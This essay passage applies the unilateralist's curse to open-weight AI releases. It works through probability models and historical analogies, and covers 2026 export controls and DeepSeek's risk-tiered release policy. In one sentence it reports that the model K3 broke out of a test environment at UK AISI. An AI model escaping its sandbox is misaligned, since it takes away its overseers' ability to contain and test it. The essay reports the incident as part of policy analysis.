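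Many people would still have preferred such a vote to Drake's own judgement. One reason is that the message was presented as coming from humanity, and a person who speaks for a group ought to have its permission. This doesn't apply to AI, since a company that publishes a model speaks only for itself. Another reason, which does apply to AI, is that Drake had no better claim than his contemporaries to decide what distant generations would inherit. If the living are all trustees for the future, one who acts alone excludes the others from the decision, and they can object to that today even if no one in the distant future ever has cause to.

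A majority vote would answer this complaint from living people if it included all of them, or at least their representatives. That is an advantage over a private decision, and it doesn't depend on any authority over the unborn. The complaint is weaker when little is at stake. Defenders of the Arecibo message say that television and radar signals had been leaking into space for decades, so the message added little to what a capable listener could already know. Hardly anyone thinks the world should vote on each television broadcast, and it would be just as unreasonable to demand a vote on every small language model.

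Astronomers have tried to settle some of this through a declaration that several of their international bodies endorsed from 1989 onward. Under the declaration, anyone who detects an extraterrestrial signal is supposed to wait for international consultations before replying. It is voluntary and covers only replies, so it didn't stop the message to Luyten's Star. Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can still send a message, even if every other observatory has decided against it.

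## The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten observatories can each send a message to a nearby star, and all ten are equally careful and want only what is good for humanity. Messages will still go out too often, because the most optimistic observatory effectively decides for the rest. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for this tendency of a group to take an action too often when any one of several well-meaning members can take it alone.

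The unilateralist's curse is a reason to doubt that a lone developer's decision to release is correct. If several developers could publish similar weights and only one wants to, its willingness is some evidence that it has misjudged the risk. This concern is separate from the arguments about consent and democracy, which were about whose decision a release is.

### How the model works

Applied to AI releases, the model has *N* developers who could each publish the weights of some AI system. The release has a true value *V*, which is positive if it would do more good than harm and is the same whoever publishes. Nobody knows *V*, so each developer estimates it and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a distribution *F*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*.

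Suppose *V* is negative, so nobody should publish. A developer avoids the mistake if its error is smaller than −*V*, which has probability *F*(−*V*). All of them avoid it with probability *F*(−*V*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one publishes wrongly is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If *V* = −1 and errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with about two thirds of errors between −1 and 1), *F*(1) is about 0.841, so a single developer publishes wrongly about 16 percent of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841⁴, or about 50 percent, and it rises to 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten. The chance approaches certainty as the number of developers grows, unless there is some limit to how badly a developer can err.

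The developers in this model are neither greedy nor biased. Their estimates are too low as often as they are too high, so the average would be a good guide. But only the highest estimate matters, and it exceeds the true value by more as the group grows, by about 1.0 on average with four developers and about 1.5 with ten. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an oil field's value wins it and pays too much.

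A useful release is rarely withheld when several developers can each make it. If *V* = +1, the chance that at least one of four developers publishes is above 99 percent, because the model stays private only if all four are too pessimistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls a related effect the "flipside" of the curse: if one state finds a way to make advanced AI safe and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it.

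The size of the errors matters as much as the number of developers. If tests were twice as accurate, the chance that at least one of four developers would wrongly release a model would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent. AI developers don't yet have tests that accurate, and Zhang warns that existing evaluations don't give enough confidence to justify holding a model back. Even experts with the same evidence can disagree about the sign of *V*. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) compares four policies for dangerous models, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted open weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

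### Raising the bar

A developer that knows about the curse can require a higher estimate before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold assuming that *V* comes from a standard normal distribution, so that half of all possible releases are harmful. A lone developer should then publish whenever its estimate is above zero. If there are two developers, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if there are four, above 1.

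The reason is that a developer's choice makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. Suppose its estimate is 1. If it were alone, its best guess about *V* would be 0.5, because under these assumptions half of any surprising estimate is likely to be error. But if the other three have held back, their estimates were all below 1, and that evidence lowers the best guess to zero. A developer with an estimate of 1 therefore has no reason to publish, and one with a lower estimate has a reason not to.

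If all four developers use this threshold, the chance that at least one releases the harmful model (*V* = −1) falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The chance that at least one releases the useful model (*V* = +1) falls only from over 99 percent to about 94 percent. This trade-off looks very good, but it depends on all four taking part. If only one raises its threshold, the chance of a harmful release falls only to 42 percent.

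The right threshold also depends on the kind of model. Most small language models are harmless, so their developers should start from a more favourable assumption and need less caution. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, the worst outcomes would do far more harm than the best would do good, so the threshold should be higher than the symmetrical calculation gives.

### The principle of conformity

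Bostrom and colleagues turn this reasoning into a moral rule, the principle of conformity. It applies to people who are acting for the common good and could each take or block an action alone. They should do so less often, by enough to cancel the bias if everyone follows the rule. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply.

Ideally, developers would share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. But this takes time, a developer may not know who else has a comparable model, and some may want to keep the details secret. People also often still disagree when they have the same facts. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* adds that scientific incentives discourage researchers from getting early advice from others, and competition between AI companies presumably does the same.

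Developers can instead discount their own estimates, as in the threshold calculation. This requires them to guess how many others could act, but not to communicate with them. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions can't disagree if their conclusions are common knowledge among them, so developers who met these conditions wouldn't need to discount. Real developers start from different assumptions, may keep their conclusions to themselves and can't do the calculations perfectly.

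The best policy may even involve chance. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper by the same three philosophers, describes a case in which each person sees only a green or a red light, which correctly signals whether to act 75 percent of the time. If harmful and useful releases are equally common and matter equally, five developers do best if each acts on a green light only about 43 percent of the time. Compared with always acting on green, this lowers the chance of a harmful release from 76 to 43 percent and the chance of a useful one from over 99 to 86 percent. It would be hard to persuade a company to let a lottery decide whether it holds back a model it believed in.

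The remaining way is to defer to the group in action while keeping one's own opinion, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer might obey existing laws and customs, follow a majority vote among those able to publish, or act on how it thinks such a vote would go. Some scientific journals, for example, agreed to screen papers for information that might help to make biological weapons. National laws help less when a release crosses borders, because the most permissive country may allow what the others forbid.

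The table applies different rules to five developers, using the same assumptions about errors.

| Rule | Harmful model (*V* = −1) comes out | Useful model (*V* = +1) comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 58% | Over 99% |
| One developer decides for all five | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one developer may block | Under 0.1% | 42% |

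A majority vote does very well here. An outlier in either direction has just one vote, so it takes three mistakes to produce the wrong result.

The bottom row shows that giving everyone a veto creates the same problem in reverse. The useful model stays private 58 percent of the time, exactly as often as the harmful model comes out when anyone may publish. Bostrom and colleagues call the two situations formally equivalent, with the sign reversed. They mention the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and a single giantess refused. Davis (2020) gives a more practical example in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*. If any one member of a review board can stop an article, whether it is published depends on the most worried reviewer.

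The curse therefore supports caution where one developer can publish alone, but boldness where a single objector can block publication.

### Rabbits, a hydrogen bomb and uranium

In 1859 Thomas Austin imported rabbits from England and released them in Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as one of the clearer cases of someone acting alone with bad results, because many others could have introduced wild rabbits and none had.

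*A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) presents genetic evidence that Austin's rabbits started the invasion, although people had already been bringing rabbits to the country for 70 years. According to the broadcaster KVIA, five arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, at least 90 more importations followed, and nearly all of today's 200 million wild rabbits descend from Austin's 24. The earlier rabbits failed to spread, probably because they lacked the wild ancestry that suited Austin's to the country.

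So Austin may not have been unusually reckless. His neighbours could easily have shared his optimism and might well have voted for his plan. The earlier failures would also have made the plan look safer than it was. Someone who infers that the next open-weight model will be harmless because all the previous ones were could be making the same mistake.

The *Progressive* magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb fits the model somewhat better. In the late 1970s only a few governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff thought that this secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a small elite control nuclear policy. They pieced the mechanism together and decided that exposing the secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb.

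The US Department of Energy sued, and in March 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published its article. The journalist, Howard Morland, had worked from public sources, so many others could presumably have done the same. That means far more people are able to act than there are governments with the bomb, which makes secrecy more fragile.

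The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had faced a similar choice forty years earlier. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat's disclosure set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

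Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. By then he thought he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the model's terms, he had found an error in his estimate of *V* too late to act on it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he or the *Progressive* acted wrongly.

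Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, was a case of the curse. He imagines that one scientist in a hundred decides to pursue research that everyone ought to leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 63 percent.

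### Shared errors

The large numbers in the model depend on developers' errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers, use many of the same tests and hire people with similar training, so they will often be wrong together. The table shows the chance of a wrongful release at *V* = −1 when errors are independent, when half of the variation in each developer's error is common to all, and when errors are identical.

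| Developers | Independent errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

If developers' errors are perfectly correlated, ten developers are no more dangerous than one, because either all of them misjudge the model or none does. Partial correlation, which seems closer to the truth, reduces the curse but leaves much of it.

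Majority voting is also less effective when developers' errors are correlated. When errors are independent, a majority vote among five developers cuts the risk to 3 percent. If the errors are identical, the vote is always unanimous, and it is wrong 16 percent of the time. In a comment under the post on vetoes, Davis similarly says that a bias shared by a whole online community is a different and harder problem, which listening to one's peers won't fix. Developers would do better to ask people outside their own circle, such as biologists and hospital managers, whose mistakes are less likely to match theirs.

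### Commercial motives and different values

Real developers also care about money. Moonshot gained users and publicity by opening its models, and Özcan and colleagues list strategic reasons for openness alongside ideals. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, says its open weights contribute to France's goal of AI sovereignty. Releases made for that purpose may benefit France without benefiting everyone.

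Self-interested developers may still need to worry about the curse. Suppose publication brings each of four developers a private gain that adds 0.5 to its estimate. The chance that a given developer publishes the harmful model rises from 16 to 31 percent, and the chance that at least one does rises from 50 to 77 percent. But some companies earn more by keeping their weights private. If publication instead brings each developer a private loss of 0.5, the chance that at least one publishes falls from 50 to 24 percent.

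Commercial competition makes the principle of conformity harder to follow, because a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories competing to develop advanced AI, and finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their resources. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would bring if every laboratory followed it. These percentages depend on invented conditions, and the paper is about the speed of research rather than publication. But a developer that held back its weights could easily find that its restraint, too, achieved much less than a common rule would.

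*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the term "unilateralist's curse" to companies that race to build artificial general intelligence because each considers its rivals less careful. This stretches the original idea, which assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. That assumption fits the release of open weights better than it fits the race. A careful company may run a hosted model more safely than a careless one would, but once the same weights are public, neither company controls them.

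Disagreement about values is a bigger problem for the model. Suppose five developers agree that a release would help thousands of small clinics and also lead to a few more successful cyberattacks. They may still disagree about whether to release, because some care more about access and others about security. If there is no correct way to weigh the two, there is no true *V* for anyone to overestimate. Someone who believes in objective moral truth could treat the disagreement as error, but would have trouble showing who was wrong. The *Progressive*'s editors and the US government probably had both kinds of disagreement, since they differed about secrecy itself as well as about its effects.

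When developers disagree about values, better tests and larger samples of opinion may not help. The developers need a fair way to decide whose values count, and the model leaves out this problem of legitimacy.

### Ellsberg and other dissenters

The principle of conformity looks worse when applied to past cases. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues concede this in their 2016 paper, in what they call a "backtest" of the principle. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed the principle by imagining a vote among these people, he would have had to keep quiet. In the 2013 version of the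 paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle also seems to have required Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

They offer several replies. People may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who did harm. Past scholars may also have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. In that case, the principle would have harmed Galileo's contemporaries but might help modern scientists, who win prizes for originality. The working paper adds that the world may just have been lucky. If scientific discoveries are all part of one large bet on innovation, its success so far doesn't prove it was wise.

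For Ellsberg, they suggest counting more votes, since the American public and opponents of the war abroad might have favoured the leak even though his colleagues didn't. That seems right, but it means the principle depends heavily on who belongs to the group. The working paper raises a related worry that conformity helps already powerful groups act together. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which society should want any one member to be able to wreck. Critics of the big AI companies could say the same of an agreement among those companies to keep all their weights private.

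*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against a general rule discouraging people from acting alone. It says that fear of punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better methods already discourage them, so another rule would slow progress. Its examples of people who acted alone for the better include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay accepts more caution about sharing weapons technology but argues that people already understand the harms there. On this view, opponents of an action should point to its specific harms rather than appeal to a general rule.

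The advice about specific harms is sensible, but the examples give little support for an irreversible AI release. A hospital that tried Semmelweis's method and found it useless could have stopped. Tubman's opponents were defending slavery, so it would be strange to say she should have averaged her estimate of the common good with theirs. The essay also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. He acted on his own judgement to avoid triggering something irreversible, which is nearly the opposite of publishing weights.

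Some of the essay's readers replied that the curse is good "until it suddenly isn't", because new technologies increasingly have global and permanent effects. Another answered that every age could say this about its own inventions. Both may be right, since the present warnings could be correct even if earlier ones were wrong. When a reader mentioned the printing press, someone replied that a text does nothing unless an audience agrees to read and spread it, whereas a model needs only one malicious user to do harm. Perhaps the most useful suggestion was to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". People would still form independent opinions, which a group needs to correct its errors, but would combine them before doing anything important.

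### Armstrong's response

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often deal with the problem. On his view, individual misjudgments matter less when somebody else can stop them. A researcher whose computer program identifies a promising malaria drug should pass it on, even if the program also predicts side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Similarly, entrepreneurs usually overestimate their ideas, but a market benefits from having many people try.

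He thinks the curse deserves most attention where that protection is missing, as with small risks of extreme disaster, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. In the 1920s, for example, governments had little ability to control pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol needed to be much more careful than a designer with an effective regulator would.

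The comparison with drug trials shows fairly well what is unusual about publishing weights. Nobody can correct a mistaken estimate after the release, and as long as approval windows remain voluntary, the developer's own review may be the only check before it.

A small laboratory's open weights can spread as widely as a large one's, and no regulator can recall them. Armstrong's view that large technology companies have more reason to worry about the curse therefore doesn't apply to open weights. His reasoning is that large companies can make a harmful product popular before regulators react, while governments can more easily regulate a small company's product afterwards.

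### Accuracy and the right to decide

A rule can remove a group's bias toward action without making the resulting decision legitimate. Bostrom and colleagues jokingly propose that only the tallest person able to act may decide. This removes the bias because the tallest person is no more likely to overestimate the value of acting than to underestimate it. But being the tallest would not give a chief executive the right to publish a dangerous model on behalf of later generations.

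The problem of legitimacy can exist without the curse. If only one company can build the model, nobody else's optimism matters and the chance of a mistake remains 16 percent. But the company has more power over later generations than it would with nine competitors, and it is no more accountable to those generations. Conversely, if ten parliaments with full authority over their own citizens each held a copy of the weights, and any one of them could publish, the harmful model would still come out 82 percent of the time.

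*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a similar distinction about AI systems that try to work out what is best for everyone without involving them. Such a system may fail to predict how people will respond. Even if it predicts correctly, the paper argues, its solution may be inadmissible because the people concerned took no part in choosing it. Similarly, a developer with a perfect estimate of *V* would avoid the curse but still face the objection about participation.

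The curse gives a well-meaning developer a reason to accept someone else's authority. Bostrom and colleagues compare their principle with Joseph Raz's test, which says a person has reason to follow directives if doing so helps her act better on reasons she already has. A developer that wants to benefit humanity may do so more reliably by accepting a group's verdict than by trusting its own estimate. This gives the group some authority over the developer, but none over people born in 2070, because they have made no estimate and aren't trying to release anything.

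It is also unclear who should belong to the group. The developers able to publish are often easy to identify, but a vote among them may favour release, because it would leave out laboratories that might have had such a model if they hadn't decided it was too dangerous to build. Perhaps a developer that intends to publish whatever the result shouldn't have a vote, because it isn't giving up any of its freedom to decide, as the others are.

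Bostrom and colleagues also consider a vote that includes everyone affected. They imagine three people able to act, two of whom are in favour, while almost all of the millions who would bear the consequences are against. In that case, it might seem morally better to count the votes of the millions too. One difficulty is that outsiders may not be able to judge a secret, such as a recipe for a more contagious virus, without learning it. This is less serious for AI weights, since testers can describe what a model does without sharing the file. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question of whether everyone affected should vote for further discussion. An imagined vote could even include people not yet born, but the developer would have to guess their votes and might well assume they agree with it.

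## Whether the most permissive developer decides for everyone

Better judgement would prevent the unilateralist's curse, but it wouldn't settle disagreements about values. Two companies may agree on the evidence about a model but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. If only one accepts the risk, it can publish the weights even if the other would have withheld them.

The most permissive developer, meaning the one most willing to release among those able to build the model, seems to decide for everyone. If that is right, a careful developer would achieve nothing by holding back, and a developer that releases the model can say someone else would have done so anyway. Whether either conclusion follows depends on what exactly the claim means.

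### The date of a release

A developer can't publish a model before it is able to build one. Let *tᵢ* be the date on which developer *i* can first build a model with some particular ability, such as carrying out a certain kind of cyberattack, and let *wᵢ* be the time it then waits before publishing the weights. Open weights with that ability first become available at

*T* = min (*tᵢ* + *wᵢ*)

where the minimum runs over all developers. A company that will never publish has an infinite wait, and one that will never manage to build the model has an infinite *t*.

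In a hypothetical case, company A can build a model today but will never publish its weights. Company B will be able to build it in month 4 and company C in month 9, and each would publish at once. The weights therefore come out in month 4 despite A's refusal. If B decides to wait a year, until month 16, C still publishes in month 9, so B's restraint delays the release by only five months.

| Who waits a year | B's date | C's date | Weights come out |
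|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 4 | Month 9 | Month 4 |
| Only B | Month 16 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Only C | Month 4 | Month 21 | Month 4 |
| B and C | Month 16 | Month 21 | Month 16 |

C gains no time by waiting alone and B gains five months, but they gain twelve months if both wait. They therefore have a reason to make an agreement. Without one, each has reason to doubt that its restraint is worth the customers it loses.

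The most permissive developer doesn't always set the release date, because skill and money matter as much as permissiveness. If B waited only three months, it would publish in month 7 and set the date ahead of C, even though C has a lower bar and doesn't wait at all. A hobbyist who would publish anything but can't afford to train a large model has no influence on the date.

A strict developer can also bring the date forward without publishing any weights. If A sells access to a hosted model and B trains its own model on that model's answers, B may be ready in month 4 instead of month 7. A could have the same effect by describing its methods in a paper or by guarding its weights badly. So A has more influence than the example suggests, because its choices also affect everyone else's *t*.

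### How far open weights trail

In 2026 the companies in A's position were mainly American and those in B's mainly Chinese. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It bases this on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. One of its earlier estimates was three months.

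Other methods give similar figures. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka looked up when a closed model had first scored as well as each open one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most open models were two to six months behind when their weights came out. K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days.

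The gap is somewhat wider for cyberattacks, where it matters more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulated networks. It also warns that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

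These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind and thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. Most people who download the largest models can't run them. Mozilla's setup for K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of Mozilla's ranking.

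Of K3's 95-day lag, Moonshot spent 84 days catching up and held the weights back for only 11, so hardly any of the delay came from its caution. By not publishing their own weights, American companies delayed open weights of K3's standard, but only by about three months. That delay has some value if people use it to repair the flaws that new models can exploit. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

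### The most permissive state

A law can delay a release by every developer it covers. If A, B and C were all in one country, its parliament could keep the weights private for as long as it liked. But if C is abroad, a permanent ban at home only delays the release from month 4 to month 9. C's government, which may have no rule on the subject, then determines the date for both countries. The problem now arises between states instead of companies. As with companies, a permissive state affects the date only if it has a developer capable of making the release.

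The problem is probably smaller at this level, because only a handful of countries have developers near the frontier. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have covered most of those developers in 2026. But no one could punish the two governments for breaking it the way a parliament can punish a company that breaks its rules.

A strict state may also drive users toward a permissive one. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. KSL reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the US government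 later lifted the restrictions.

Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that this unpredictable access encouraged people to adopt Chinese open-weight models. In June, use of Chinese models on the OpenRouter marketplace tripled from the month before, while use of American ones rose by two thirds. The directive can't explain all of that, since Chinese models were also far cheaper. A test job that cost $2.75 on Fable cost about 4 cents on DeepSeek's best model.

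Developers might move to a laxer country, though governments can try to stop them. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, under rules China proposed in October 2026, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad first.

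### China's draft export rules

If some capable developer will always publish at once, everyone else's restraint delays a release by a few months at most. It therefore matters a great deal whether the most permissive developers remain so. The autumn of 2026 was a fair test of this, because the strongest open weights had typically come from China. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) had warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the Chinese state's support for open weights might not last. Observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, but Webster (2026) noted in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that the releases had continued.

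On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they wanted to ban or restrict. According to Ding and Anderson, the draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Exporting other large models, including their weights, would require a licence. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or usage.

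By ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the second, including K3. More would soon pass the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

The draft may restrict open weights less than these thresholds suggest. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that exports for open-source AI development would get automatic licences upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If officials count every release of weights as open-source development, the licence will be a formality. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives companies a reason to rush out their largest models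 before the rules become final, so announcing the rules in advance can speed up some releases before the rules delay any.

### What Chinese developers changed

The companies acted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

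DeepSeek stated in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* that it publicly released all its model weights under a permissive licence. Then, on 3 December 2026, it published a policy that makes future releases depend on risk in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the policy's three levels in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. Inc. Russia adds that an internal ethics committee gives the approval for the middle level.

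| Level | How the model compares in an area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary checks |
| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open-weight model, but short of the global frontier | An analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards, tests with the guardrails off, and the committee's approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
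| L3 | At or beyond the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show and document a sufficient margin of safety |

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) stresses that the policy doesn't close any particular model. DeepSeek will approve hosted access and the release of weights separately, so it could sell access to a model through its website and still keep the weights private. The distinction is sensible, given how much control a host keeps over its model.

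The policy still leaves the decision with DeepSeek. Its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, as Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports, and the company documents its margin of safety internally. Actualno also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6 percent of 857 models from China's nine leading AI companies. A developer that sincerely follows its own policy may judge better than before, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether it does.

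DeepSeek's levels also depend on what its rivals do. A model that equals the best closed systems at hacking in January would be L3. By summer the closed systems might have surpassed it, making the same model L2, and it would be L1 once another company had published something stronger. If DeepSeek reclassifies models as the industry advances, the policy is closer to a waiting period than to a ban, and at the pace of 2026 the wait might be well under a year. One permissive rival could shorten the wait for DeepSeek too.

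### Whether the permissive end can move

Several of the most permissive developers raised their standards for release within a few months, so the lowest standard can change. But the change was narrow. Tencent and Moonshot held back certain skills, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed frontier at release than K3 had been. The wait in the formula grew for cyberattacks and stayed close to zero for most other abilities.

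Even the longer wait for cyberattacks depends on whether users can restore the missing skills. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can protect against malicious fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect.

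The timing suggests that the government's draft contributed to these changes, but other pressures were growing too. In October the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and K3 had broken out of a test environment at UK AISI. Alibaba may also expect to earn more by selling access to its best model than by giving it away. It's hard to say how much each factor mattered, but the companies evidently weren't bound to publish everything as soon as they could.

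Pressure doesn't work on every developer, or always in the same direction. Meta went the other way in October with Muse Spark Open, and Raschka's list of open-weight models includes Amazon's Ergo. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says that developers should open up frontier capabilities as widely as possible. If Chinese companies hold back and American ones don't, the American companies will make the decision. The lag would then grow only by the time the next willing developer needs to catch up, as when B's year of waiting added five months.

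The claim that the most permissive developer decides for everyone is therefore true at any given moment, because some developer is the first to publish. It doesn't show that restraint is useless, because release dates aren't fixed in advance and whether one developer waits affects how much the others can achieve by waiting.

### If someone else would have done it

A developer that publishes a risky model can argue that someone else would have published it anyway. This replaceability argument combines a prediction about rivals with the moral assumption that an act isn't wrong if the outcome would have been the same without it.

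The prediction is rarely true as stated. Even if C would have published the weights by month 9, B released them five months earlier, and whatever criminals do with them in those months results from B's release. B also deserves credit only for giving honest users the weights five months early, since they would have got them from C in month 9. The argument therefore reduces both the good and the harm attributable to B's decision, without making it a better decision.

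A small doubt about C also changes the result a great deal, because a release is permanent. Count the months over the next century in which people have the weights only because of B. If C is certain to publish in month 9, there are five. If there is a 1 percent chance that neither C nor anyone else would have published all century, the expected number is:

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,196 ≈ 17

With a 20 percent chance, it is about 243 months, or 20 years. A century without a release is an extreme assumption. But C might have gone bankrupt, found a fault in testing or come under a new law, and B is hardly an impartial judge of how likely that was.

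Some people stretch the argument to cover models that no rival could have published. In his post on K3, thezvi complains about commentators who say American companies should drop their precautions on stronger models because a weaker Chinese model has been released. As he puts it, they reason that the genie is out of the bottle, "so release the bigger genie". But if rivals need another year to match a model, releasing it now gives people something they couldn't get elsewhere during that year.

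The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral assumption in his 1975 article "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred armed bandits who find a hundred villagers, each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. On their first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. On the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover thought it absurd that the second raid was any more acceptable, and concluded that a share in a harm counts even when it is too small to notice.

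B's excuse is a little different, because B released the whole model and says only that C was next in line. Derek Parfit discusses a closer case in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made things worse for him, given what the other did, but both acted wrongly. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

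Parfit's principle fits two developers who publish equivalent weights in the same week. If both had waited, the public would have got the weights later, so neither can excuse itself by pointing at the other. The principle fits less well if developer B publishes and developer C then sees no reason to. C hasn't done anything, so there is no set of harmful acts for B to share in. That hardly excuses B, which alone released the weights, just as a contract killer is still guilty if his client could have hired someone else.

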